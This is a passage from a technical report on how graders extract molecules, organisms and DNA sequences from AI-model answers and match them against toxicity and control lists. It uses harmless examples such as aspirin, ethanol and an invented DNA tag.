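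| `CC(=O)OC1CCCCC1C(=O)O` | ring carbons in capitals | accepted as a different molecule |

In the last row, the capitals turn the benzene ring into a cyclohexane ring, which has six more hydrogens. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) lists capitals in place of lowercase carbons among the mistakes that make strings in databases invalid. Capitalizing one ring carbon makes the string invalid because the remaining five cannot pair up, but if all six are capitalized, the string is valid. An extractor that converts text to capitals before searching it would make this error with every aromatic compound written in SMILES.

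*UnCorrupt SMILES* sorts RDKit's error messages into six classes. Tao and colleagues applied these classes to invalid strings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a bracket error in about half and a valence error in 22%. Valence errors may be more common than that, because they counted only the first error in each string and RDKit doesn't check valence if the brackets are wrong. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* found that a model trained on SMILES had difficulty generating molecules with many rings, partly because the strings are longer and partly because the right place for a ring digit depends on the rest of the string.

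The parser also accepts some input that nobody meant as a structure. The letter C is a complete SMILES string for methane, so an extractor that tries every word in the parser would find methane in "vitamin C". RDKit reads an empty string as a molecule with no atoms and reports no error, so a script should also check the number of atoms.

Even for real structures, successful parsing is weak evidence that the molecule is right. *ConfRetro* predicts the starting materials for a given product. Of its ten highest-ranked suggestions for each product, 97.0% parsed, but only 69.0% passed a round-trip test, in which a second model has to predict the original product from the suggested materials.

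### Comparing molecules instead of strings

A program has to put a valid string and its reference into canonical form before comparing them, because the same molecule can be written in more than one way. `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol, read from opposite ends. `COC` has the same letters and the same formula, C2H6O, but it is dimethyl ether, a different compound, because its oxygen sits between the two carbons.

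Canonicalisation discards the order in which the writer listed the atoms. RDKit builds the molecule's graph, ranks the atoms by properties such as their element and their neighbours, and writes a new string that follows the ranks. `CCO` and `OCC` produce the same graph, so both become `CCO`. `COC` produces a different graph and remains `COC`.

Aspirin and another molecule with the same formula make a larger example:

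```
CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O       aspirin
CC(=O)Oc1cccc(C(=O)O)c1     3-acetoxybenzoic acid
```

Both strings parse, but their canonical forms differ because the acid group in the second is one position further around the ring. A model could make this mistake by opening the branch one atom too early. Both strings have the same functional groups, so a reader who doesn't count the ring atoms might miss the error.

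The best reference is often in the answer itself. If the prose contains "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" and the model's string is the second one above, OPSIN can convert the name to a structure and RDKit can canonicalise both structures. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which structure was intended. As with an ambiguous name, the extractor should send both structures to the checking tool and record the conflict.

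A grader who shows structures to a judge model should canonicalise them too. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) cite earlier tests in which models did significantly worse on non-canonical strings, although the choice of string would not affect a model that understood the structure. In *MolecularIQ*, their benchmark of questions that RDKit can answer exactly, they randomly vary the string used for each molecule.

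### Which differences to ignore

Two strings can have different canonical forms and still describe what a chemist would call the same substance. Before comparing them, a program therefore needs rules for which differences to ignore. Each rule can create false matches, but omitting it can cause the program to miss real ones.

| Difference | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` (aspirin) | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)[O-].[Na+]` (its sodium salt) |
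| Charge | `CC(=O)O` (acetic acid) | `CC(=O)[O-]` (acetate) |
| Tautomer | `Oc1ccccn1` (2-hydroxypyridine) | `O=c1cccc[nH]1` (2-pyridone) |
| Stereochemistry | `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C` (spearmint carvone) | `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C` (caraway carvone) |
| Isotope | `CCO` (ethanol) | `[13CH3]CO` (ethanol with a carbon-13 label) |

The dot in the sodium salt's SMILES string separates parts that have no bond between them. A common rule keeps only the largest part, which removes the sodium. But a dot can also separate the ingredients of a mixture, and the same rule would reduce `CCO.CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` to aspirin and lose the ethanol. Checking every part separately avoids losing ingredients.

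Removing the sodium leaves an ion, which matches aspirin only after the program adds a hydrogen to neutralise it. A pipeline that handles salts but not charge will therefore miss the match. Some charges cannot be neutralised by adding or removing a hydrogen. In choline, a nutrient with the string `C[N+](C)(C)CCO`, the positive nitrogen has four bonds to carbon and no hydrogen to remove, so the charge has to stay.

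Tautomers are forms of a substance that turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves and a double bond shifts with it. The tautomers 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone interconvert readily, but RDKit gives them different canonical strings unless the user runs its tautomer function. That function may erase the stereochemistry of a carbon if it lets a hydrogen move away from that carbon.

The two mirror-image forms of carvone, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway, differ by a single `@` in their written structures. Language models often omit these stereochemistry marks. The resulting string doesn't specify either form, so an exact comparison with a list that includes the marks would fail. Removing the marks from both sides restores the match, but it also makes the two forms match each other. Isotope labels rarely affect chemical behaviour, so dropping them is usually right, unless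 the compound is listed because the isotope is radioactive.

A grader can apply more than one set of rules by comparing the strings as written, then repeating the comparison after each simplification and recording the first level at which they match. A reviewer learns much more from "matches aspirin after removing sodium and neutralising" than from "match". If the strings match only after stereochemistry is removed, the grader can send them to a chemist.

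### How often models write the right structure

Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, measured how well models write structures and whether the format makes a difference. They proposed a format called MolJSON, in which the model lists the atoms and then the bonds. Ethanol looks like this:

```
{"atoms": [{"id": "C1", "element": "C"},
           {"id": "C2", "element": "C"},
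           {"id": "O1", "element": "O"}],
 "bonds": [{"source": "C1", "target": "C2", "order": 1},
           {"source": "C2", "target": "O1", "order": 1}],
 "charges": null,
 "aromatic_n_h": null}
```

This is much longer than `CCO`, but the writer doesn't have to find a route through the molecule or keep track of open brackets and ring digits. The entries can be in any order.

The main test used 9,201 molecules that had entered PubChem between October and December 2025, after the release of the GPT-5 models. The sample was spread across molecules with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and zero to three rings. GPT-5 translated each molecule between formats at its low reasoning setting and without tools. An answer counted as correct only if its canonical SMILES matched the original molecule's.

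| GPT-5 reads | GPT-5 writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| systematic name | SMILES | 43.7% |
| systematic name | MolJSON | 71.0% |
| MolJSON | SMILES | 48.3% |
| SMILES | MolJSON | 92.3% |

GPT-5 could evidently parse most SMILES strings, since it converted 92.3% of them into correct atom lists. It was worse at writing SMILES, even when given every atom and bond. Many of its failures to translate a name into SMILES must therefore have been errors of notation. An extractor that needs a language model to produce a structure would do better to request the atoms and bonds and use RDKit to generate the SMILES.

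Many of the errors are due to a molecule's size and rings. Among molecules without rings, accuracy in writing SMILES fell significantly as the number of atoms grew, while accuracy in writing atom lists fell least. Fused rings, which share a bond as in naphthalene, led to errors in both names and SMILES. In a separate task, GPT-5 had to count the bonds between two atoms. When given a name, it was right for 96.9% of molecules without fused rings and 66.2% of those with them. When given an atom list, it was right 98.5% of the time for both groups. When asked to invent a molecule with two fused rings that met certain conditions, it succeeded in 41.5% of its SMILES answers and 91.5% of its atom lists.

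These percentages describe an older model under restrictive settings. The study does not include newer models, but its results suggest that they would do better, since the SMILES score on the fused-ring task rose from 0% for GPT-5-nano to 18.1% for GPT-5-mini and 41.5% for GPT-5. The sample is drawn from recent additions to a database, which are mostly obscure compounds and therefore harder than everyday ones like aspirin, whose string probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data. Runcie and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out stereochemistry, salts and isotopes, so the results do not cover several of the differences in the previous table. For systematic names, OPSIN is far more accurate than the model is in either format.

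An earlier paper, *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025), raises doubts about using a model to check itself. Models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview were given the ingredients of 300 reactions, once as SMILES and once as names, and asked to predict the product. The two predictions agreed at most 1% more often than chance. This measure is strict, because only identical outputs count as agreement, and models that often get the product wrong have many ways to disagree. But one of the models, o3-mini, also translated correctly between names and SMILES only 0.3% of the time, so it could hardly have recognised that the two inputs described the same molecules.

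Yan and colleagues then trained smaller models to give matching predictions for both formats. Agreement rose but accuracy hardly changed, and for complicated reactions the models often gave the same wrong product in both formats. So if a model writes both a name and a SMILES string for a compound, a conflict between them is useful to know about, but agreement is weak evidence that the structure is correct. The same is true of agreement between lookup services that share data. A database record or a structure taken from the tested answer's own wording is a more independent reference.

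### Should software repair a broken string?

SELFIES offers a way to automatically fix a string that fails to parse. It is another line notation for molecules, designed so that every sequence of its symbols decodes to a valid molecule. The decoder tracks how many bonds the current atom can still form. If the next symbol requires more than that, the decoder reduces the bond to what is available.

Language models write SELFIES poorly. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the structure that matched a text description. After unknown symbols were removed, all of its SELFIES answers were valid, but only 17.9% were the right molecule, compared with 28.0% of its SMILES answers. The researchers therefore had the model write SMILES and built a program, SmiSelf, to repair the errors. SmiSelf reads an invalid SMILES string with a tolerant parser that skips errors such as a surplus bracket, translates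 the resulting graph into SELFIES, and decodes it back into SMILES.

One of their examples is a damaged version of aspirin:

```
CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)
```

SmiSelf skips the last bracket. The double bond after the second `C1` would give that ring carbon five bonds, so the decoder makes it a single bond, and the result is aspirin.

The same rules would turn `C#C=C` into `C#CC` (propyne) by changing the second bond to a single bond. But the writer may have meant `C=C=C` (propadiene), which has the same formula and also differs from the broken string by one character. The decoder reads from the left and keeps the first bond, so it would return propyne whichever molecule the writer meant.

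The overall results suggest that most repairs produce the wrong molecule. SmiSelf raised the share of GPT-4's strings that were valid from 89.9% to 100%, but the share that gave the correct molecule rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%. About one in fifty of the strings that needed repair therefore became the right molecule, compared with 31% of the strings that were valid from the start. Using GPT-3.5 for the repairs raised validity to 98.1% and left the share of correct molecules at 28.0%.

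This fits Skinnider's (2024) argument about models that generate new molecules, in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*. Researchers had treated invalid strings as a defect and designed ways to prevent them. According to a summary in Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link*, Skinnider showed that invalid strings tend to be low-probability samples from the model. Discarding them therefore improves the remaining set, and forcing every output to be valid makes the model worse.

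Repair is useful in design work, where any member of a class will do. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for acrylates, a family of building blocks for plastics, only 23% of the strings were valid and 19% were acrylates. After repair with SmiSelf, all were valid and 83% were acrylates. An extractor, however, needs the specific molecule the answer refers to. Repair replaces a visible parsing error with a molecule that wasn't in the answer, and even a close relative of the intended molecule may have a different legal status or toxicity.

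An extractor also cannot simply discard invalid strings, as a generator can, because part of the answer would be lost without any record. It can instead store a suggested repair beside the original string. If the answer also names the compound, and the structure OPSIN generates from that name matches the repair, the repair is probably right. Otherwise, the item should stay unresolved.

### What happens after parsing

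*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that depends heavily on the parsed structure. It judges molecules from 28 generative models, most of them specialised programs rather than chatbots. RDKit parses each molecule and extracts its structural features. The pipeline then searches 83,925 compounds with known hazards or toxicity data for the most similar ones, and a language model compares the new molecule with them and gives a verdict.

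Searching for similar compounds matters more than the language model's own knowledge. On molecules with known labels, DeepSeek-V3 alone was right in 62% of cases, averaged over eight kinds of toxicity. Using only the retrieved compounds gave 74%, and combining the two gave 80%. But a wrong structure would retrieve the wrong compounds, and the language model would then write a plausible explanation based on them.

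The main result for each generator is the share of its molecules that the pipeline predicts to be toxic. Xu and colleagues define validity as a separate measure, but they give no validity figures and do not state whether strings that fail to parse count towards the total. That could affect the ranking. Tao and colleagues list validity rates for three of the same generators on the same set of text descriptions, which allows a rough calculation for respiratory toxicity:

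| Generator | Valid strings | Reported toxic share | Toxic share of valid strings, if invalid ones counted as non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolT5 | 77.2% | 50.8% | 65.8% |
| TGM-DLM | 87.1% | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| MolReGPT | 88.7% | 59.1% | 66.6% |

Generators look safer in the third column the fewer valid strings they produced. If invalid strings counted as non-toxic, MolT5's lead would come from its invalid output, and TGM-DLM would have the lowest share. Three generators are too few to show that this happened, and the validity rates may have differed between the two studies, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing the denominator.

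*Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* shows how large the effect of such a choice can be. It compares SMILES with a variant that has simpler brackets and ring marks. Valid predictions in the two formats were about equally similar to the correct fragments (0.67 and 0.66 out of 1), but only 43.5% of the SMILES predictions were valid, against 54.2% for the variant. With invalid strings scored as zero, the averages would be about 0.29 and 0.36. Scoring a failure as zero is fair when a high score is good. In a hazard check, zero means "safe", so the same rule would fail open and pass invalid strings as safe.

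A grader can avoid choosing a denominator by reporting a range. Suppose an evaluation extracts 100 structures, 90 of them parse, and 9 of those match a control list. The share of matches is then between 9%, if none of the ten structures that failed to parse are on the list, and 19%, if all of them are.

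## What can be extracted when an answer does not name the substance or organism?

Answers often refer to a substance without giving a systematic name or a structure, using phrases such as "baking soda", "an alkyl ester", "a solvent that boils near 78 °C" or "the product of step 2". How a program can handle such a phrase depends on whether the missing information is in a dictionary, elsewhere in the answer, or nowhere.

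| Wording | What a program can resolve | What context can add | What stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or common name: "baking soda" | the structure, from a dictionary | the brand or country, if the recipe varies | a product with an unpublished recipe |
| Class name: "an alkyl ester" | a pattern that every member fits | a later sentence that names the member | the member, if the answer never gives it |
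| Property or use: "a solvent that boils near 78 °C" | a list of candidates | further properties, or the purpose of the step | the choice between the remaining candidates |
| Reference back: "the product of step 2" | the compound in that step's heading | the chemistry of the step | a product that no part of the answer identifies |

A trade name can stand for several substances. An original Alka-Seltzer tablet contains aspirin, citric acid and sodium bicarbonate, so a dictionary that stores only one structure per name would omit two of them.

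Class names are easy to mistake for compound names. Lowe, whose thesis describes a system for extracting reactions from patents, uses pyridine as an example. "Pyridine" is a specific compound, "pyridines" is a class, a "pyridine ring" is part of a larger molecule, and "the pyridine from example 2" is a compound described elsewhere in the document. His system treats "a" or "an" before the word, a plural ending or a following "derivative" as signs of a class, and "ring" or "group" as signs of a fragment. It treats any name without these cues as a specific compound. An extractor that copied only "pyridine" from all four phrases would send the tool the same molecule each time, which would probably be right only for the first.

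Descriptions are harder, and Lowe's system has no category for them. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, ethyl acetate at 77 °C and butanone at 80 °C, so all three fit "a solvent that boils near 78 °C". If the answer adds that the solvent mixes with water in any proportion, only ethanol of the three still fits. But a database search can't rule out substances that aren't in the database.

### References back to earlier text

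Linguists call a phrase that refers back to something earlier an anaphor. This invented procedure contains several:

> Step 1: sodium acetylsalicylate (compound 1). Stir aspirin (1.8 g) and sodium bicarbonate (0.84 g) in water (20 mL) until the fizzing stops. Filter the mixture and rinse the filter with ethanol. Evaporation gives 1.9 g of the title compound as a white solid.
>
> Step 2: Dissolve compound 1 in water.

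"Compound 1" and "the title compound" both denote sodium acetylsalicylate, the sodium salt of aspirin. This is called co-reference. "The mixture" denotes something made from the aspirin, the bicarbonate and the water, a looser link that linguists call bridging. *Stress Testing BERT Anaphora Resolution Models for Reaction Extraction in Chemical Patents* (Yueh, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2023) uses four types of bridging, which link a mixture to its ingredients, a substance to the same substance after a change of condition, a product to the chemicals that purify it, and a chemical to its container.

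Phrases such as "the mixture" and "the solution" make up 90% of the anaphors in ChEMU-Ref, a collection of annotated patent excerpts, according to *Few-Shot Anaphora Resolution in Scientific Protocols via Mixtures of In-Context Experts* (2022). Working out what they refer to can require chemical knowledge. For example, once the fizzing stops, the mixture in step 1 contains the sodium salt and very little aspirin, although the text mentions only aspirin going in. *Integrating knowledge bases to improve coreference and bridging resolution* (2024) describes bridging as harder than coreference, and found that adding outside chemical knowledge to a model improved both.

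Yueh and colleagues cite F1 scores of 0.821 and 0.927 for two earlier systems on ChEMU-Ref. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The second system classifies the relation between two phrases. Yueh and colleagues' own version of that task uses 11,832 pairs of phrases that annotators had already linked, so the model only has to choose among the five relations. An extractor working on a new answer would first have to find the phrases and decide which ones are related, so it could miss many references even if it scored high on classifying relations.

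### How Lowe's system finds compounds and roles

Lowe's system first stores the compound in each heading, along with any label such as "compound 1", so that later mentions can be linked to it. It then recognises four kinds of reference: a compound's label, a procedure ("from step 1"), an abbreviation in brackets after a full name, and a set of phrases that it links to the heading compound, which includes "title compound" and "desired product" but not "the mixture".

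Next, the system separates the reaction from the workup, the steps that isolate and purify the product. Verbs such as "filter", "wash" and "dry" signal the start of the workup. In the example, ethanol comes after "filter", so the system should leave it out of the reaction. That suits a database of reactions, but a hazard check needs every chemical in the answer, so its extractor should keep the workup chemicals and label them.

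Each remaining chemical is then assigned a role. Sodium acetylsalicylate is the product because "gives the title compound" describes a yield. Water is the solvent because it follows "in". Catalysts are chemicals that the tagging software marks as catalysts, chemicals on a list of known catalysts, and some metal compounds. Everything else is a reactant by default, including aspirin and sodium bicarbonate.

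Finally, a program tries to trace every atom of the product to a reactant. This step, called atom mapping, can reveal a missing reactant. If the extractor had overlooked the sodium bicarbonate, the sodium in the product would have no source and the mapping would fail. Atom mapping cannot reveal a missing solvent or catalyst, since these normally contribute no atoms to the product.

Lowe ran the system on 65,034 organic chemistry patent applications from 2008 to 2011. It found 484,259 reactions that passed atom mapping, and 424,621 of these also met his stricter criteria. He checked a random sample of 100 reactions from this stricter set by hand and found 96.4% recall and 88.9% precision for chemicals. Most of the false positives were workup chemicals, especially the first one added after the reaction, because the phrase "was added" often appears in patents without the chemical's purpose.

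The system was much better at attaching quantities to reagents (98.8%) than to products (64.9%), because a reagent's quantity usually stands in brackets beside its name. The product's often comes at the end, as in "The yield is 1.9 g", where the reader has to infer which substance it belongs to. Accuracy on roles also depended on how openly the text states them:

| Role | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|
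| Product | 99 of 100 |
| Reactant | 241 of 244 |
| Solvent | 85 of 99 |
| Catalyst | 10 of 24 |
| Other chemicals that the reaction does not consume | 0 of 7 |

Results were poor for catalysts because procedures rarely describe what happens to each chemical. Lowe sometimes had to work out the likely mechanism before he could label a chemical. *From Tokenization to Self-Supervision* describes role labels from a later benchmark that avoids this problem by putting reagents and catalysts in one category.

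Only 22% of the reactions had no errors in chemicals, quantities or roles, but 95% had the right product and main starting material. An evaluator could accept most of the remaining errors when checking which compounds an answer involves, but not when checking whether the quantities would work.

These results provide little information about unnamed substances, because the stricter criteria excluded any reaction with a class name or fragment among its chemicals, or with a product that the software couldn't convert to a structure. Lowe also did not count a reagent as missed if the text only implied it, for example with a statement that the reaction followed an earlier one. The 96.4% is therefore recall for mostly named substances, in reactions that had already passed a consistency check.

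References to procedures were a recurring cause of the serious failures. "Example 2" can mean the compound made there, a compound made in the same way, or the procedure itself. In another failure, the system had not linked some compounds to their number labels, so it could not tell which compounds later uses of the numbers referred to. It could also count one substance twice, once by name and once by reference. A grader should merge such duplicates before adding up quantities.

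A newer design uses a language model to resolve references before extraction begins. In *Molecular Identifier Visual Prompt and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model lists the possible products, then checks whether each one's procedure is self-contained or depends on a reference such as "Compound 8" or "last compound". It resolves those references and extracts the chemicals from the completed text. A grading program would also have to keep the original wording, so that a reviewer could tell which names the answer gave at that point and which ones the model inserted.

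### Control lists that define families

Even a fully identified compound can be hard to find on a control list, because some lists define classes too. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention include families, each defined by a scaffold, the fixed part of the molecule, with a choice of groups at certain positions. A harmless imitation of such an entry could look like this:

```
scaffold:   CC(=O)O-R
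R:          methyl, ethyl, propyl or isopropyl
example:    ethyl acetate
```

A search for the printed name finds one spelling of one member. A structure query tests whether a molecule has the scaffold and an allowed group:

| Name in the answer | SMILES | Name search | Structure query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ethyl acetate | `CC(=O)OCC` | match | match |
| ethyl ethanoate (the same compound) | `CC(=O)OCC` | no match | match |
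| isopropyl acetate | `CC(=O)OC(C)C` | no match | match |
| butyl acetate | `CC(=O)OCCCC` | no match | no match, because the group is too large |

Real chemical families can be very large. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) report in *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* that the first entry of Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers more than two million chemicals. The *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) from OPCW, which implements the convention, contains up to 35,849 chemicals across all the schedules. Even if they all belonged to that first entry, the database would cover less than 2% of it. OPCW states that the families make an exhaustive database impossible. CAS registry numbers can't cover every family member either, because a compound that nobody has reported has no number.

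The size of a family also depends on what counts as a separate chemical. Costanzi and colleagues describe an entry that has only ten combinations of groups but covers 84 known chemicals, because salts and isotope-labelled versions have their own registry numbers. The Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinates export controls, lists 89 precursors individually rather than by family. Customs officers can use such a list without training in chemistry, but it covers far fewer chemicals.

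Costanzi's group at American University and the Stimson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, developed the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) so that non-chemists could use both kinds of list. The user enters a name, a CAS number or a structural identifier such as a SMILES string, or draws the molecule. Commercial software converts the input to a structure and standardises it, so that variants such as salts and isotope-labelled versions count as the same chemical. The tool then compares this structure with a database of individual structures and generic structures for chemical families, and shows the matching entries for each control list.

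Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* describes the first field test, in which a Canadian response team used the tool in a simulated chemical emergency during a military exercise. The developers also tried it on randomly selected, anonymised information from real customs declarations, according to Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024). Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes the findings but gives no success rate. "Under the right circumstances", the tool quickly converted a name or number and determined whether it matched an entry. But it could not pick the relevant information out of a declaration, and it failed to convert some names and numbers, so testers had to look up further details in databases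 such as PubChem before a search would work. Stimson Center concluded that frontline officers could not use it directly.

The reported weaknesses were mostly in the steps before the matching. In a customs declaration, the chemical's name appears among quantities, concentrations and packaging details, and a model's answer has much more text around it. Costanzi and colleagues also report that the software could not convert the name or CAS number of one isotope-labelled compound, although it could read the compound's SMILES and InChI. American University has since released CMF-CW, a free web application by Costanzi that converts names to structures with its own software and checks them against individual chemicals and families.

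These tools check one substance at a time, so when an answer gives only a class, the extractor has to compare one class with another. "A methyl or ethyl ester of acetic acid" falls entirely within the imitation entry above, so it counts as a match even though the answer does not specify which ester. "An alkyl acetate" only overlaps with the entry, because it includes ethyl acetate, which the entry covers, and butyl acetate, which it does not. The right result is "possible match, member unresolved". Testing a typical member instead would give a definite result that the answer's wording does not support.

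### Matching organisms to a taxonomy

The extractor has to look up organism names because organisms have no equivalent of a molecular structure that a program could compute from the name. A taxonomy database gives each organism an accepted name, known synonyms and a place in a tree of species, genera and larger groups. "Baker's yeast", "brewer's yeast" and "*S. cerevisiae*" can all lead to the record for *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Synonyms matter because biologists reclassify organisms. In 2020, for example, they moved *Lactobacillus plantarum*, a bacterium used to ferment vegetables, to a new genus and renamed it *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*. A list that uses one name will miss an answer that uses the other unless the program links both to the same record.

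Abbreviations need context. "*E. coli*" nearly always means the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, but it can also mean *Entamoeba coli*, a harmless amoeba of the human gut. If the full name appears earlier in the answer, the program can use it. Strain names are harder to interpret because many are short codes. "K-12" is a harmless laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, but it can also refer to American schools. The verdict can depend on the strain, since some other strains of the same species cause disease. An extractor that reduces "*E. coli* K-12" to the species loses the strain, and one that finds only "*E. coli*" should record the strain as unknown.

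The taxonomic tree can do for organisms part of what a structure query does for chemicals. If a list covers a whole genus, a program can look up the species in the answer, move up to its genus and find the match, even if the species itself isn't listed. This doesn't work for groups that people define by use, such as "yeast", which covers fungi from several branches of the tree.

Gerson and Remmal (2021) tested this kind of matching for border control in a simulation on 70 commercial shipments to Canada. Their system recognises taxonomic names on invoices, links them to several databases and flags regulated species. Existing procedures had released 63% of the shipments in error, and the system was significantly more effective. The result supports checking names against taxonomies, but invoices list goods by name, while an answer may refer to an organism only as "the culture from step 1".

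### Should the extractor fill in what the answer leaves out?

Suppose an answer says "dissolve the aspirin in the usual alcohol". A chemist would probably think of ethanol, but the tool can check the solvent only if the extractor writes it explicitly, as `CCO`.

The argument for filling in the name is that a reader with some training would mentally fill in "ethanol" without noticing it was missing. A capability evaluation measures how much an answer would help somebody, so leaving the item out makes the answer look less useful than it is. It also makes the grade depend on style, because two answers with the same practical content would score differently if one used more shorthand.

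If the extractor filled in a missing name, the grade would measure the extractor's knowledge as well as the tested model's. If the request was "Which solvent should I use?", an extractor that turns "the usual alcohol" into ethanol has answered the question for the model. It may also be wrong, since the writer could have meant 2-propanol. A language model used as an extractor may fill such gaps without marking them, so the final report would show a definite verdict on a compound that was not in the answer.

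Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. One wants to know what a trained reader could do with the answer, and the other wants to know what the model supplied. An extractor can serve both by recording where each identity came from:

| Basis | Wording | Where the identity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "ethanol" | the words themselves |
| Resolved | "compound 1" | an earlier line of the answer |
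| From the request | "it", when the tester asked about aspirin | the tester |
| Inferred | "the usual alcohol" | the extractor's general knowledge |

In the third row, the request names a substance and the answer says only "it". The extractor needs to link "it" to the named substance so that it can attach quantities and instructions correctly. But the model should get no credit for identifying the substance, because the tester named it.

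The boundary between stated and inferred is not always sharp. "Baking soda" needs a dictionary, yet every dictionary gives the same compound, so it is reasonable to treat it as stated. A description that fits one known substance is closer to the line. A workable test is whether two people with the answer and an ordinary reference book would independently arrive at the same item. If they might not, the item is inferred, and the record should include the alternatives:

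```
text in answer:   "the usual alcohol"
item:             ethanol, CCO
basis:            inferred
reason:           common solvent for aspirin
alternatives:     2-propanol, CC(C)O
```

Roles and quantities need the same label. For example, when Lowe's system finds no solvent in a reaction, it may assign that role to a known solvent that has no stated amount. The system has then inferred the chemical's role, even though the text states its identity.

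Evaluators can then report two match rates, one without inferred items and one with them. If 12 of 50 answers contain a match among their stated and resolved items, and 7 more contain one only among their inferred items, the rate is 24% without inference and 38% with it. Evaluators should use the 24% to support a claim that the model itself supplies listed substances, but they must account for the 38% and any unresolved items before claiming that its answers are safe. If a chemist rejects an inference, the evaluator can remove that item and recalculate the second rate without repeating the extraction.

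## How are DNA and protein sequences extracted from prose?

An answer that contains a DNA or protein sequence normally spells out every letter, so the extractor doesn't need to convert a name into a sequence. It has to find where the sequence starts and ends, copy it exactly, and link it to what the answer says about it. In the closest system that anyone has tested, linking caused more errors than copying.

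### Telling a sequence from a word

Biologists write DNA with four letters, A, C, G and T. They also use eleven ambiguity codes for positions where more than one letter is possible, such as R for "A or G" and N for "any". Proteins have an alphabet of 20 letters, one for each standard amino acid. The larger the alphabet, the more often ordinary text passes as a sequence:

| Alphabet | Letters | A legal English word | Share of random ten-letter strings that are legal |
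|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 4 | TAG | 1 in 135 million |
| DNA with ambiguity codes | 15 | STANDARD | 1 in 245 |
| Protein | 20 | PEPTIDE | 1 in 14 |

The last column is only a rough guide because English words aren't random strings. Still, ten letters in a row from the four-letter DNA alphabet are almost certainly DNA, while a possible protein sequence needs further evidence, such as its length, the word "sequence" nearby or a letter count in the answer. Removing spaces before the search makes false matches more likely. For example, the heading "FILTERED WATER SAMPLES" would become a valid 20-letter protein sequence.

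An extractor that accepts ambiguity codes everywhere will match the word "STANDARD", while one that rejects them will split `ATGGCTNGCAAAGGTTAA` at the N and return pieces of 6 and 11 letters. One workable rule is to start a match only on several plain DNA letters in a row, then let it continue through ambiguity codes.

Any plain DNA string is also a valid protein sequence, so the extractor has to record which type it found. If the type is unclear from the answer, the extractor can submit the string once as each type.

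### One tag in seven layouts

The invented 18-letter tag from the first section, `ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA`, could appear in an answer in any of these forms. The last row shows the short protein it encodes.

| As written | What is different | What the extractor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| `5'-ATG GCT TGC AAA GGT TAA-3'` | direction marks, a space after every three letters | remove the marks and close the gaps |
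| `1 atggcttgca aaggttaa` | position number, blocks of ten, lower case | remove the number and join the blocks |
| `ATGGCTTGC-` then `AAAGGTTAA` | a line break with a hyphen | join the lines |
| `AUGGCUUGCAAAGGUUAA` | RNA, which has U where DNA has T | change U to T if the tool accepts only DNA |
| `3'-AATTGGAAACGTTCGGTA-5'` | the same strand written backwards | reverse the string |
| `AUGGCUUGCAAAGGUUAAdTdT` | RNA with two DNA letters added at the end | read `dTdT` as TT and record the modification |
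| `Met-Ala-Cys-Lys-Gly` | three-letter amino-acid codes | translate to `MACKG` |

A tempting shortcut is to delete everything that isn't a letter and capitalise the rest. This works for the first three rows and damages the last three without causing an error:

- The backwards strand keeps its letters in the wrong order. Search programs usually check the opposite strand of DNA as well, but that strand has A and T swapped and C and G swapped, so the check would not find the reversed string.
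- `dTdT` becomes `DTDT`. D is the ambiguity code for "A, G or T", so two letters turn into four.
- The protein becomes `METALACYSLYSGLY`. All 15 letters are legal, and the string is just long enough to pass the rule that Quan and colleagues used to find proteins in answers.

Gaps are harder to handle because they can be ambiguous. In "use ATGGCTTGC AAAGGTTAA", the writer may have broken one sequence in two or listed two separate ones. The extractor can create a sequence that isn't in the answer if it joins the pieces, or split a real one if it doesn't. If the answer includes a sequence length, the extractor can use it to decide. Otherwise, it can submit the two pieces and the joined string, and record that the correct reading is uncertain.

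### How Seek & Blastn reads a paper

The closest tested precedent is Seek & Blastn, a research integrity tool described in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé, Grima and colleagues, 2019). The program extracts short strings of DNA or RNA from a paper, identifies the claim made about each and checks that claim against a database. Laboratories use these strings to switch off a gene or to copy a chosen stretch of DNA, and papers describe each one either as targeting a human gene or as a control that targets nothing. Readers can't check these descriptions by eye, so errors survive peer review.

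The program first converts the PDF to text. This loses table layout and can put a page header in the middle of a paragraph, so a cleaning step deletes lines that recur throughout the document. It also deletes the reference list. Three finite-state automata, which OPSIN also uses for chemical names, then process each sentence word by word.

The first automaton collects sequences. It starts when a word begins with 5′ or consists only of the letters A, T, C, G and U. It then adds the following words made up of those letters, which joins sequences split by spaces or line breaks, and stops at a 3′ mark or another sign that the sequence has ended. A rule like this could mistakenly include the word "A" from the surrounding English.

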